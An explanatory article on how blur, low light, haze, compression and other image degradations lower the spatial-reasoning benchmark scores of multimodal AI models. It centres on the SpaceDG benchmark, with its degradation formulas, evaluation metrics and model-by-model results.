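# How blur, low light and weather affect the spatial reasoning of multimodal AI models

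## What spatial reasoning tests measure and why clean images matter

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images as input. Given photographs of a room, it can name the furniture. It can also try to estimate how far the sofa is from the television, or tell which way the camera turned between two shots. Researchers call this second kind of task spatial reasoning, and they test it with questions about distance, direction, size, position or camera movement. A household robot needs spatial reasoning to reach a cup, and a driving system needs it to judge a gap in traffic.

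Researchers mostly test spatial reasoning on clean images, which have no blur, darkness or other damage. Cameras in everyday use also produce images that are dark, smeared, taken through rain on the lens, or blocky from compression over a weak connection. Each of these is a degradation (some papers say "corruption"), a loss of image quality caused by optics, movement, weather, lighting, the sensor or compression. If a model judges distances less accurately from degraded images, its published score overstates how well it will work for users.

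### From pixels to an answer

A language model works on a sequence of vectors. Each vector is a list of numbers that represents a token, roughly a word or part of a word. An image has to be converted to the same form. In the common design, a vision encoder cuts the image into a grid of square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side. A frame of 640 × 480 pixels, cut into 16-pixel squares, gives 40 × 30 = 1,200 patches. The encoder turns the colour values of each patch into one vector and adds information about the patch's position in the grid. Several neural-network layers then pass information between the patches, so that the vector for a piece of table edge comes to reflect the rest of the table. A small connecting network converts the results into vectors of the size the language model uses, and the language model processes them in one sequence with the words of the question.

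Many systems also shrink the image or merge neighbouring patches to save computation. *From Indoor to Open World*, a CVPR 2026 paper, introduces OSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning in streets and shopping malls. The GPT models it evaluated received 32 frames per video in a low-quality mode that used a fixed 85 tokens per frame, although the camera had recorded at 1080p. Some fine detail can therefore be lost even when the original footage is sharp and well lit.

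Image quality matters more for spatial answers than for captions. *SpaceDG* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists object boundaries, relative positions and consistency between views as evidence that spatial reasoning often depends on. Boundaries show an object's apparent size, which helps indicate its distance. For a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels, a chair one metre tall and five metres away fills 500 × 1 / 5 = 100 pixels of the image's height. An error of 10 pixels in that height would change the calculated distance to 4.5 or 5.6 metres, but the caption "a chair by the window" would still be correct. Blur smears the edges and darkness hides them. A model may not do this calculation internally, but edge positions still hold much of the information about distance.

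Questions about several photographs also require the model to recognise that a tree in one picture is the same tree in another. In *MMSI-Bench*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) sorted the reasoning errors of three models into four types. For all three models, the largest share of errors came from failing to match points between images and rebuild the scene from them. These errors occurred on images with no added degradation. Degradation that removes texture would leave fewer points to match.

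### The tests and their scores

*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a set of over 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real indoor spaces. One question is "What is the distance between the keyboard and the TV, in meters?" Others are about the size of a room, the number of cabinets, or the turns a robot must make to get from the bed to the toilet. Human testers averaged 79% on a 400-question subset, 33 points above the best model at the time.

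That lead has mostly gone. In *SpatialSpeak* (2026), a system built on a 4-billion-parameter model scores 73.0, just ahead of 72.6 for a rival called GeoThinker-8B. *SpatialMind* (2026) claims the record among models of 8 to 10 billion parameters with 72.3, which GeoThinker's score seems to contradict. *SpatialSpeak* gets its top score after adding several large spatial datasets to its training. A method in *From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence* (2026) reaches 61.4 without any extra training. Scores are lower on ReVSI, a newer video test that both this paper and *SpatialSpeak* treat as their primary one. *SpatialSpeak* scores 62.8 on it, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 60.9.

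MMSI-Bench has 1,000 multiple-choice questions that each require more than one image to answer. Six researchers in 3D vision spent more than 300 hours writing them by hand. In one question, the solver must work out where a bathroom is relative to a sleeping area. In the reference solution, the pink bench is east of the bed and the white wall is to the south, so the bathroom is at the southeast corner. Humans score 97%. GPT-5, the best of the 37 models in the original paper, scored 41.9%, compared with 25% for guessing.

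The third test, MindCube, was introduced in *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) and covers things that the current view does not show. In one sample question, the model gets four photographs from different viewpoints and must say whether you would get closer to the window if you stood at the first viewpoint, turned right and walked forward. GPT-4o got it wrong because it could not work out where each view belonged in the room. Five people who answered a sample of the questions averaged 94.55%, while the best model in the original comparison scored 47.62% and chance was 32.35%. A model's accuracy can vary widely within the test. GPT-5 scored 93.33% when the camera had turned on the spot and 34.17% when it had moved around among objects.

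The model scores for MMSI-Bench and MindCube date from 2025. The 10-billion-parameter *SpatialMind* model averages 71.6 over six spatial benchmarks, including MindCube, which suggests that the 2025 scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Researchers still use both MMSI-Bench and MindCube, as in *S-Agent 2.0* (2026), which uses a general coding agent to answer spatial questions.

### How curators choose the images

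Of these benchmarks, OSI-Bench has the clearest account of how its footage was selected. Its makers pushed a cart with a stereo camera and a laser scanner through streets and malls at walking pace. According to the supplement to *From Indoor to Open World*, they then reviewed the recordings by hand and discarded sequences with "poor visual quality (e.g., blur, low light)" or nothing worth asking about. That left 20 hours of footage, of which about 6 went into the benchmark. A multimodal model later filtered out questions about objects that were hard to see because something blocked the view. Even with this filtering, OSI-Bench is a hard test. The best score in a recent comparison, in *From Sight to Foresight* (2026), is 35.0, achieved by one of two systems named SpatialMind.

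Wang and colleagues applied a similar rule to the MindCube image groups they took from ARKitScenes, a public collection of indoor scans. They required certain key frames to be "free from motion blur" and to show their objects clearly.

It is less clear how clean the videos in VSI-Bench are. Yang and colleagues filtered out low-quality videos, but the criterion they describe is incomplete 3D reconstruction, where the scan has holes and the recorded object positions no longer match the video. Software has trouble reconstructing a room from murky or blurred footage, so this filter probably removed some of the worst recordings. Handheld scans of this kind probably still contain some blurred frames. The team also left out very small objects to make the visual part of the task easier.

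For MMSI-Bench, three reviewers removed questions that were ambiguous because they provided too little visual information. This would exclude photographs too dark to make out, but not ones that are merely dim. The benchmark's sources include nuScenes, a driving dataset with recordings at night and in rain, so it may well contain a few degraded images.

The builders of these tests keep the images clean because they want to measure reasoning about space. If the footage were murky, a wrong answer could mean either that the model failed to see an object or that it failed to work out where the object was. Yang and colleagues could attribute about 71% of the VSI-Bench errors they examined, all by Gemini 1.5 Pro, to spatial reasoning and not to perception or language. Clean footage makes that kind of diagnosis possible, but it also means that the score measures reasoning only under good viewing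 conditions, which is narrower than a robot buyer might assume.

### Degradation, attack and the ImageNet-C precedent

Degradations such as blur and fog arise without an attacker. In an adversarial attack, someone computes a change to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, to force a wrong answer. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) separates the two and covers only degradations. Attack studies test the worst case an opponent can find, while degradation studies measure how damage that nobody designed affects the score, so it makes sense to ask how often each kind of damage occurs. A model that holds up against fog may still fail under attack, and vice versa.

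Most tests of this kind descend from ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It was for image classifiers, programs that give a picture a single label such as "beagle". Hendrycks and Dietterich took the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, and applied 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
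- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type has five levels of severity, each defined by a setting such as blur width or JPEG quality. One photograph therefore yields 75 damaged versions, all with the same correct label.

Spatial tests can adopt that last feature only with care. A photograph of a beagle still shows a beagle after elastic distortion, but the distortion can change the apparent distance between two chairs because it moves the edges a viewer would use to judge it. Severity levels also rest on the assumption that a stronger setting makes a question harder. Saxena and colleagues doubt that this holds across different types of damage for multimodal models.

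### How to measure the damage

The simplest measure is the drop, in percentage points:

drop = clean score − degraded score

On its own a drop is hard to interpret, because a model can score points without looking at anything. *From Indoor to Open World* has a good illustration. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw a miniature bed, one-third scale and 0.75 metres long, and gave its length as 1.9 metres, as for an ordinary double bed. It stuck to 1.9 metres even with a real cat in the picture for scale. With a full-size bed the same habit would have earned nearly full marks, and no amount of blur would have lowered them. Researchers therefore also record a no-image baseline, the score a model gets from the question text alone, and subtract it:

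visual gain = clean score − no-image baseline

On VSI-Bench, GPT-4o scored 34.0 with the video and 14.5 without it, a visual gain of 19.5 points. Scores without video vary widely by question type. LongVILA-8B got 47.5% on the object-counting questions without video, largely because it tends to answer "2", which is often right. On object size, models without the video did much better than a fixed guess would, presumably because they had learned the typical sizes of objects such as sofas. A small drop in score on such questions when the image is degraded may mean that the model handled the degradation well, or that it was hardly using the image in the first place.

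Saxena and colleagues put the two quantities together as the relative corruption error:

relative corruption error = drop / visual gain × 100%

A relative corruption error of 100% means the degraded image helps the model no more than having no image. Above 100%, the model would have scored higher without the image. If blur lowered GPT-4o's score on VSI-Bench by 5 points, its relative corruption error would be 5 divided by its visual gain of 19.5, or about 26%. For a model with a clean score of 54 and the same baseline, the same 5-point drop would give about 13%. The ratio is unreliable when the visual gain is small. With a gain of 7 points, a random change of one point in the degraded score moves the ratio by 14 percentage points, and with a gain near zero the ratio is meaningless.

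Numerical answers need a measure of their own, since hardly anyone, human or model, will say exactly 2.00 metres. Yang and colleagues introduced mean relative accuracy for VSI-Bench, and SpaceDG and OSI-Bench use it too. Write y for the true value and ŷ for the model's answer. For each of ten thresholds θ = 0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95, the answer passes if

|ŷ − y| / y < 1 − θ

and the score is the share of thresholds that it passes. Say the true distance is 2.00 metres and the model answers 2.36. The error is 0.36 / 2.00 = 18%. The ten thresholds allow errors below 50%, 45%, 40%, 35%, 30%, 25%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. The answer passes the first seven and fails the last three, so it scores 0.7.

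Because the score changes in steps, it can miss the effect of a degraded image. Any answer from 2.30 up to just under 2.40 metres scores 0.7, so a degradation that moves the model's answer from 2.31 to 2.39 does not change the score. Every error of 50% or more scores zero, which means a model that was already off by half on the clean image cannot score any lower on the dark one. Benchmark averages also mix these partial scores with plain accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so an overall drop quoted to a tenth of a point needs careful interpretation.

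### The case that clean scores overstate performance

The argument is short. Images in use are often degraded; degradation lowers spatial accuracy; the tests leave such images out; so the test scores are higher than what users will get. The measures above allow a more exact version. If a share p of the images in use has a certain degradation, and that degradation costs the model a certain drop, then

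overstatement = sum over all degradations of (p × drop)

In a hypothetical example, a fifth of a robot's frames are dark and the model scores 15 points lower on them, while a tenth are blurred and it scores 10 points lower on those. The clean score is then 3 + 1 = 4 points too high as an estimate of performance on the robot. A large drop from a rare degradation may matter less than a small drop from a constant one. This calculation covers only image quality, and a model may also do worse in use because the rooms or questions differ from those in the test.

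An experiment can test whether degradation lowers accuracy by asking the same question about clean and degraded versions of the same view, at a severity that real cameras produce. It also needs a no-image baseline to show how much accuracy the models could lose. Zhou and colleagues ran such a comparison on 25 models, and all of them averaged lower on degraded images than on clean ones. MindCube offers some indirect support from undegraded photographs. Wang and colleagues examined how accuracy changed with how much of an object was visible, chiefly using GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL. Accuracy fell by 50.7% on average from fully visible to fully hidden, most steeply between "mostly visible" and "mostly occluded". When objects were heavily hidden, the models often guessed from what was nearby.

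Yang and colleagues found that the number of video frames a model receives makes little difference to its VSI-Bench score, which suggests that neighbouring frames largely repeat each other. A robot that loses three frames to a sudden jolt may then lose very little accuracy, whereas darkness and haze spoil every frame. A drop in accuracy measured on one or two photographs could therefore overstate the effect of motion blur in video but be about right for a badly lit corridor.

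The selection rules for OSI-Bench and for part of MindCube support the claim that these tests leave out degraded images. The support is weaker for VSI-Bench, and there is hardly any for MMSI-Bench. The argument that test scores overstate performance in use only requires degraded images to be rarer in the test than in use, though the overstatement would be smaller for a test that includes some night driving.

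Zhou and colleagues call image degradations common conditions for machines that operate in the physical world. This is plausible, but it is the hardest of the claims to quantify. The formula requires a value of p for each type and severity of damage, and those values will differ between a warehouse robot under steady lamps and a delivery drone in November. To get them, someone would have to draw a random sample of frames from the logs of working cameras and grade them.

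## How SpaceDG degrades a scene without changing the right answer

Zhou and colleagues released SpaceDG in May 2026 to supply matching clean and degraded images in bulk, with questions whose right answers stay the same. They turn video of a real room into a 3D model and take every distance and direction from that model. They add blur, darkness or other degradation only when they render an image of the room, so it doesn't change the stored answers.

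### From video to a measured room

The rooms come from ScanNet++, a public collection of indoor scans. *ScanNet++* (Yeshwanth, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how apartments, classrooms, offices, laboratories and workshops were recorded with a laser scanner, a high-end stills camera and an iPhone. The iPhone video of a medium-sized room lasts about two minutes and is shot at 1920 × 1440 pixels and 60 frames a second, with automatic focus and exposure. The collection has grown from 460 scenes to 1,006, according to ScanNet++'s *Documentation*, and ScanNet++ reports less motion blur in the new scenes.

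Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Holi-Spatial*, set out the automatic pipeline that SpaceDG builds on. It needs only video, so the geometry comes from the footage and not from the laser scans. There are four main steps:

1. A program called COLMAP matches points between overlapping frames and works out where the camera stood for each one. A neural network, Depth Anything 3, estimates how far away the surface behind each pixel is.
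2. 3D Gaussian Splatting turns these estimates into a model of the room, made of many small translucent blobs. Each blob has a position, shape, colour and opacity. To draw a view, the renderer projects the blobs onto the image of a virtual camera and blends them from front to back. An optimiser adjusts the blobs until the drawn views match the original frames.
3. SAM 3, a program that outlines objects in images, produces a mask for each object in selected frames. The pipeline then uses depth to place the masked pixels in 3D. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pixel 200 to the right of the image centre and 3 metres deep belongs to a point 200 × 3 / 1,000 = 0.6 metres to the right of the camera's axis.
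4. The pipeline fits a 3D box around each object's points. It merges boxes from different frames if they have the same category and overlap enough.

The pipeline depends heavily on the second step. When Gao and colleagues skipped it and used the network's raw depth estimates, only 13% of the resulting boxes matched a real object, and the pipeline found 31% of the objects. With the step included, 81% of the boxes matched a real object, and the pipeline found 89% of the objects.

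In these figures, a box counts as a match if its overlap with the hand-drawn one (shared volume divided by combined volume) is at least 25%. Under a stricter 50% rule, the pipeline had an average precision of 70 out of 100 on ten ScanNet++ scenes. Even that rule is loose for questions about size, because a box with the right footprint and half the right height would pass. Some of SpaceDG's "correct" sizes and distances are probably noticeably off. The same error applies to the clean and degraded versions of a question, so it should lower both scores and, if anything, make the drop look smaller than it is.

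### Turning measurements into questions

A question has to refer to an object in words, because a marker drawn on the picture would give its position away. A multimodal model therefore writes a short description of each object, such as "white grid-patterned paper with rectangular cells". The instructions forbid phrases like "on the left", which would be false from another viewpoint. The pipeline then fills in question templates of 11 types:

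- two about the camera: how it moved between two views, and how it turned
- three about the camera and an object: the object's distance, its relative direction, and its compass direction in another view
- six about objects: the distance between two of them, their compass directions, which is longer or taller, the dimensions of one, whether it is present, and how many there are

One question shows two views of a kitchen and asks whether the camera moved more than 0.83 metres between them. The answer is no. The distance depends only on the two camera positions. For example, if they were 0.3 metres apart in one horizontal direction and 0.4 metres apart in the other, the camera would have moved √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 metres.

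A harder question involves a cardboard box in one image and the grid-patterned paper in another. The solver learns that the box is north relative to the first image and must give the direction of the paper relative to the second. To reach the answer, south-west, the solver has to work out how the second camera was turned relative to the first, and so where north lies in the second image. A third, simpler question is how many jackets the picture shows, and the answer is one.

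Several rules remove questions with borderline answers. The pipeline discards camera rotations below 5°. For yes-or-no questions about movement, it keeps the threshold at least 15% away from the true distance. Some direction questions divide the horizontal plane into eight 45° sectors. If the true direction is within 3° of a boundary, the neighbouring sector cannot appear as a wrong option. Size comparisons allow closer cases. Two objects count as equally long only if their computed lengths differ by less than 0.01, presumably in metres, so a difference of two centimetres can decide the answer even though the boxes are hardly accurate enough to measure it.

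Qwen3-VL-32B, an open multimodal model, then checked the questions against the clean images and removed any whose description could fit more than one object. A human expert screened the remaining candidates for the test, leaving about 2,000, and two more experts reviewed those independently. They removed ambiguous descriptions, wrong answers and badly formed options. Reviewers can catch a box around the wrong object, but they are unlikely to notice one that makes a cupboard 10 centimetres too wide.

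The final test, SpaceDG-Bench, has 1,102 questions from 320 scenes. Of these questions, 379 use one image and 723 use more than one. Every question comes with clean images and with nine degraded versions, which makes 9,918 degraded question instances. Any drop in a model's score between clean and degraded images is therefore measured on the same questions. The training set has 971,090 questions from 584 other scenes, and each appears with only one type of degradation.

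### Why degrade a 3D model

Real haze hides a far wall more than a near chair. A simple filter applied to a photograph can't reproduce this because it has no depth information, so it adds the same grey to every pixel. A renderer working from a 3D model has the depth of every pixel, so it can add the right amount of haze to each one. This also keeps the haze consistent between views. If a cabinet is 2 metres from the first camera and 4 metres from the second, it will be hazier in the second image by the correct amount. A flat filter would make the two images inconsistent, and an AI model might fail because of that.

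This advantage matters more for some of the nine degradations than for others. Haze, defocus and motion blur depend on depth, and lens distortion benefits from redrawing the scene with a different lens. An ordinary photograph would work nearly as well for darkness, over-exposure, compression and low resolution. Zhou and colleagues say the effect of water droplets depends on depth, but their formula for the droplets does not include depth.

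The clean images are also rendered from the 3D model, so any flaws in it would appear in them. Gao and colleagues warn that their pipeline may do worse on footage with motion blur, few viewpoints or heavily hidden objects. An AI model's clean score on SpaceDG-Bench may therefore be slightly lower than it would be on photographs of the same rooms.

The right answer also stays fixed only if the question is about the room itself. Some templates use the wording "How many … are visible in this image?" In a nearly black picture, "none" is a defensible reply, but the stored answer is still the number from the clean view. Lens distortion can also pull objects into the frame from just outside it, which would make a stored count too low unless the pipeline recounts for the new lens. Questions about the sizes of objects or the distances between them don't have these problems.

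### The nine degradations

Zhou and colleagues sort the degradations into four groups. The optical and dynamic group contains defocus, distortion and motion blur.

For defocus, they use the standard approximation of a thin lens. A point at depth d, seen by a lens with aperture a focused at depth f, spreads into a disc of radius

r = a × |d − f| / d

The blur radius is zero at the focus depth. With an aperture setting of 12, a point at twice the focus depth gets a radius of 6, and a point at half the focus depth gets 12. The renderer widens each blob accordingly and makes it more transparent, so the total light stays the same.

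Distortion imitates a wide-angle or fisheye lens. If light arrives at an angle θ from the centre of the view, the renderer places it as if the angle were

θ_d = θ × (1 + k₁θ² + k₂θ⁴ + k₃θ⁶ + k₄θ⁸)

In the test, k₁ is about −0.24 and the other coefficients are almost zero. This moves a point half a radian (29°) off-centre to 0.47 radians. An ordinary lens of the same focal length would put it at tan 0.5 = 0.55, so the point is about 14% closer to the middle of the picture. The distortion also makes straight door frames near the edge look bent.

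Motion blur comes from a camera that moves while the shutter is open. The renderer draws 80 sub-frames along a short camera path and averages them:

I_blur = (1/80) × (I₁ + I₂ + … + I₈₀)

Nearby objects smear more than distant ones. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a sideways movement of 0.3 metres smears an object 1 metre away across 150 pixels, and an object 5 metres away across 30. SpaceDG averages the 80 sub-frames in linear light, where pixel values are proportional to the amount of light, unlike the values stored in an image file. If a white lamp covers an otherwise black pixel for 20 of the sub-frames, the pixel receives 25% of the lamp's light, which an image file stores as about 53% of its maximum value. Averaging the stored values instead would give 25%, making the streak much too dark.

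Haze and water droplets make up the meteorological group. The haze formula is Koschmieder's law:

I = J × e^(−βd) + A × (1 − e^(−βd))

Here J is the light from the object, A is the light the haze adds, β is the haze's density, and d is the depth. When βd = 1, e^(−1) = 37% of the object's light reaches the camera, and the haze supplies the rest of the mixture. At twice that depth, 14% arrives. For droplets, the program generates a bumpy surface that represents water on the lens. The slope at each pixel determines how far that part of the picture shifts, and the program then adds blur and bright reflections.

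The photometric group covers low light and over-exposure, which the program also calculates in linear light. For low light it reduces the exposure and adds two kinds of noise:

I_noisy = k × Poisson(e × I / k) + Normal(0, σ²)

In this formula, e is the exposure, I is the clean brightness, k is the sensor's gain, and σ is the strength of the read noise. The Poisson term represents photon noise, which occurs because light arrives as separate photons. If a pixel receives N photons on average, the actual count is typically off by about √N. For 10,000 photons, the typical error is 100, or 1%. If the exposure falls to 0.4% of its original level, the average is 40 photons and the typical error is about 6, or 16%. The second term is read noise, which comes from the electronics. It stays the same as the light dims, so it makes up a larger share of a dark image.

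Over-exposure multiplies the light and caps it at the sensor's maximum. Two surfaces whose light exceeds the maximum become the same white, so the edge between them disappears.

The last two degradations are digital. JPEG compression divides the picture into small blocks, describes each as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. At low quality, the rounding removes most of the fine patterns, which makes the blocks visible. To simulate low resolution, the program shrinks the picture and then enlarges it to its original size, so a model receives the usual number of pixels but much less information.

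### Ordinary or extreme?

The settings of SpaceDG-Bench are easier to judge in everyday terms:

| Degradation | Test setting | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus | aperture 10–15 | a point at twice the focus depth blurs to a radius of 5–7.5 pixels |
| Distortion | k₁ from −0.24 to −0.23 | a fisheye look, with bent lines near the edges |
| Motion blur | movement 0.2–0.35, rotation 0.06–0.12 | 20–35 cm and 3–7° in one exposure, if the units are metres and radians |
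| Haze | density 3.5–6.0 | 0.2–3% of the light from the farthest surface arrives, if depth runs from 0 to 1 |
| Water droplets | strength 0.3–0.5 | patches of the picture shift and soften |
| Low light | exposure 0.003–0.005 | 0.3–0.5% of the normal light |
| Over-exposure | exposure 7–10 | 7–10 times the normal light |
| JPEG compression | quality 2–5 | the bottom of a scale that goes to 100 |
| Low resolution | scale 0.02–0.05 | 2–5% of the width and height |

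Zhou and colleagues do not state the units for haze or motion. If depth were in metres, a haze density of 3.5 would let through only 3% of the light from an object one metre away, and most of a room would be almost invisible. But in their published example of haze, Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite still recognised a kitchen counter, although the question did not mention a kitchen. The program more likely scales depth so that the farthest surface is at 1. At a density of 3.5, a surface halfway back would then keep 17% of its light, which in a room five metres deep is closer to thick smoke than to morning haze.

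Several of the other settings are harsh too. Shrinking a 1920 × 1440 frame to 2–5% of its width and height leaves between 38 × 29 and 96 × 72 pixels, which is smaller than most thumbnails. The test uses a JPEG quality of 5, while many programs save at about 75, and even a poor video call rarely looks as bad as quality 5. A camera that records 60 frames a second can expose each frame for at most a sixtieth of a second. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 2.3 centimetres in that time, about a tenth of the motion the test seems to assume.

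SpaceDG's low-light setting would dim an office lit at 400 lux to between 1.2 and 2 lux, not much more than a candle gives at one metre. Household robots may well have to work in rooms that dark, but their cameras would normally use a longer exposure and a higher gain, producing a grainy and perhaps blurred picture. In SpaceDG the picture stays dark. At 0.4% exposure, a pure white wall has a pixel value of about 21 out of 255 before noise. The test represents a camera that cannot adjust or has already reached its limit.

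Distortion and over-exposure are closer to everyday conditions. Many robots use fisheye lenses, and an indoor camera can easily overexpose the area around a sunny window. The nine settings are therefore not equally severe, so a ranking of the degradations on this test partly reflects how severe Zhou and colleagues made each one.

Zhou and colleagues call the degradations common, but they also describe the conditions their human testers faced as "extreme visual degradation." Both descriptions fit, because the types of damage are common and most of the strengths are extreme. A large drop on SpaceDG-Bench is therefore good evidence that a model's spatial reasoning can fail in very bad images, but much weaker evidence about how the model would handle mild degradation, such as a slightly dim hallway.

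### What the test leaves out

SpaceDG covers only indoor scenes, because ScanNet++ does. Zhou and colleagues also note that it lacks rain, snow, lens flare and rolling shutter, the slant that appears when a sensor records a moving scene row by row. A delivery robot or a car would encounter all four. The test does include haze, although haze is rare in apartments and offices.

The main test applies one degradation at a time. In practice, degradations often occur together, since a camera in a dark room needs a longer exposure, which adds motion blur. Zhou and colleagues therefore made six mixtures. "Night capture", for example, combines low light with motion blur and low resolution. In each mixture, the main degradation keeps its usual setting and the others are milder.

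SpaceDG gives each type of degradation a single range of severity, whereas ImageNet-C has five levels. The results therefore cannot show whether accuracy falls steadily as a picture gets darker or stays level until some point and then drops sharply. If a robot's dim frames have 20% of the normal light rather than 0.4%, the drop on SpaceDG-Bench is the wrong one for estimating how far scores on clean images overstate the robot's performance, and it is probably much too large.

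## What 25 models and human testers lost on SpaceDG-Bench

The 25 models that Zhou and colleagues tested scored an average of 6.9 points lower on the degraded images of SpaceDG-Bench than on the clean ones, while human testers scored 20.9 points lower. Each model answered all 1,102 questions in one clean and nine degraded versions, without any training for the test. The models included commercial ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Alibaba, a larger number of open models, and five trained for spatial questions or for robots.

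| | Clean | Degraded, average of nine | Drop | Low light alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 80.4 | 59.5 | 20.9 | 51.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 63.1 | 56.7 | 6.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 58.3 | 46.0 | 12.3 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 55.0 | 45.2 | 9.8 | 36.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 44.2 | 8.2 | 37.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.3 | 46.2 | 4.1 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.1 | 42.1 | 7.0 | 36.1 |

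Over all 25 models, the average drop ranges from 1.5 points for Cambrian-S-7B, a spatial model, to 12.7 for Google's open Gemma-4-26B.

Scores rose in five of the 225 combinations of model and degradation, by 1.1 points at most. Gemini-3.1-Pro, for example, scored 63.1 on clean images and 63.6 with lens distortion. These rises are probably chance, because a score near 50 on 1,102 questions would have a standard error of about 1.5 points if every answer were marked either right or wrong.

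### What the images were worth

GPT-5.4's drop of 4.1 points is more serious than it looks, because most of its clean score doesn't depend on the images. When Zhou and colleagues gave it the questions alone, it scored 35.1. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 33.5 in the same way. These are the only two models with a no-image baseline, and their relative corruption errors are:

GPT-5.4: (50.3 − 46.2) / (50.3 − 35.1) = 4.1 / 15.2 = 27%

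Qwen3-VL-8B: (49.1 − 42.1) / (49.1 − 33.5) = 7.0 / 15.6 = 45%

On average, image degradation erased about a quarter of the points GPT-5.4 gained from having an image, and nearly half of those Qwen3-VL-8B gained. Low light erased 51% and 83%, respectively. Qwen3-VL-8B scored only 2.6 points higher with a dark image than with no image.

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the baselines that the degraded images still hold plenty of useful information. They are right, even about the dark images, since Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 51.2 on them. Qwen3-VL-8B couldn't extract much of the information.

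On the six mixtures of degradations, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 37.0, about the same as in low light alone. The two hardest were "night capture", at 31.5, and "wet-lens motion", which combines water droplets, motion blur and low light, at 32.5. Both scores are below the model's no-image baseline of 33.5, which puts the relative corruption error at 113% and 106%. The differences from the baseline are small enough to be chance, so the images gave the model no measurable help, but it would be too strong to claim that they misled it. A backlit scene with motion blur was much easier, at 44.7.

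Gemma-4-26B fell from 43.7 on clean images to 23.5 in low light, about ten points below the other two models' scores with no image. Its own score without an image is unknown. It may have scored this low because it often answered "no" or "none" when it couldn't make out an object, which would be wrong more often than a guess based on what rooms usually contain.

Cambrian-S-7B scored 28.4 on clean images, less than GPT-5.4 scored with no images. Its score had little room to fall, so its tiny drop on degraded images is not a sign of robustness.

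### Clean scores as a guide to rank

Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 52.4 to 50.3 on clean images, but GPT-5.4 leads by 46.2 to 44.2 on degraded ones. Both gaps are so small that another set of questions could reverse them. Claude lost 8.2 points and GPT-5.4 lost 4.1 on identical questions, and that difference is firmer evidence than either gap.

Qwen3.6-Plus ranked second of the 25 models on clean images but sixth on degraded ones, while GPT-5.4 rose from eleventh to fifth. Gemini-3.1-Pro ranked first on both.

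Scores on clean images can also exaggerate the benefit of a bigger model. The Qwen3-VL models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters scored 48.5, 49.1 and 55.0 on clean images and 34.8, 36.1 and 36.8 in low light, so the largest model's lead over the smallest shrank from 6.5 points to 2.0. In the related Qwen3.5 family, the 27-billion-parameter model beat the 9-billion-parameter one by 6.2 points on clean images but lost to it by 2.2 in low light.

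This pattern is not general. Averaged over all nine degradations, Qwen3-VL-32B still led the 4-billion version by 5.5 points. InternVL3.5, another open family, showed the opposite of the Qwen pattern in low light, where the 38-billion version's lead over the 8-billion version grew to 8.9 points, from 6.2 on clean images. A buyer would have to test the particular model under the particular degradation.

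Training on spatial questions may also make models more robust. Zhou and colleagues infer this from the average losses they report, 5.5 points for specialised spatial and robot models and 7.6 for general ones. The published scores give 5.5 only if Cambrian-S-7B is left out. With it, the average is 4.7.

Comparing averages of different models is weak evidence. The data include one close pair, InternVL3-8B and SenseNova-SI-InternVL3-8B, which is the same model after spatial training. The trained version lost more points, falling 4.6 (from 57.9 to 53.3), while the original fell 2.4 (from 42.5 to 40.1).

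Relative corruption error might put the trained version ahead again. If both models would score 34 without images, the original lost 28% of what it gained from seeing them, and the trained version lost 19%. But spatial training also teaches a model how big sofas usually are, which could raise its score without images. If that score were 42, the trained version's loss would be 29%. It is therefore unproven that spatial training reduces sensitivity to degradation, but it clearly improves results on degraded images, where the trained version scored 13.2 points higher.

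All of these models were available by May 2026, and several now have successors. Two later tests include newer models, although their questions and degradations differ from those of SpaceDG-Bench. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) added increasing amounts of visual noise to images in questions about spatial and physical reasoning:

| Model | Clean | Strongest noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.1 | 64.0 |
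| Claude Opus 5 | 62.4 | 56.2 |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.7 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8 | 49.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.2 | 39.1 |

The two leading models are 1.7 points apart on clean images and 7.8 apart on the noisiest ones, so models with similar clean scores can differ widely under noise. The small drops for Gemini and GPT are encouraging, but noise is fairly mild damage because it leaves the outlines of large objects in place, whereas darkness or heavy blur can remove them.

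On *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), however, the newest of three 27-billion-parameter models from Alibaba had the largest drop. The benchmark tests video reasoning under 12 degradations, including rain, fog, defocus and underexposure. Qwen3.8 lost 9.1 points on average, while the older Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.5 lost 7.8 and 7.9.

Larger Qwen3.5 models lost more points on SpaceDG-Bench but fewer in *GRAPE-Bench*. The models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters lost 6.7, 7.6 and 11.7 points on SpaceDG-Bench, and 10.2, 9.3 and 7.9 in *GRAPE-Bench*.

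### Which degradations did most harm

Low light was the worst of the nine degradations for 21 of the 25 models. The mean drops, calculated from the published scores, are:

| Degradation | Mean drop, 25 models | Drop, human testers |
|---|---|---|
| Low light | 12.0 | 28.7 |
| Defocus | 9.1 | 18.2 |
| Haze | 9.1 | 24.9 |
| Low resolution | 8.4 | 18.4 |
| Motion blur | 8.1 | 29.5 |
| Water droplets | 6.8 | 11.4 |
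| JPEG compression | 3.9 | 19.0 |
| Over-exposure | 3.5 | 24.6 |
| Distortion | 1.5 | 13.4 |

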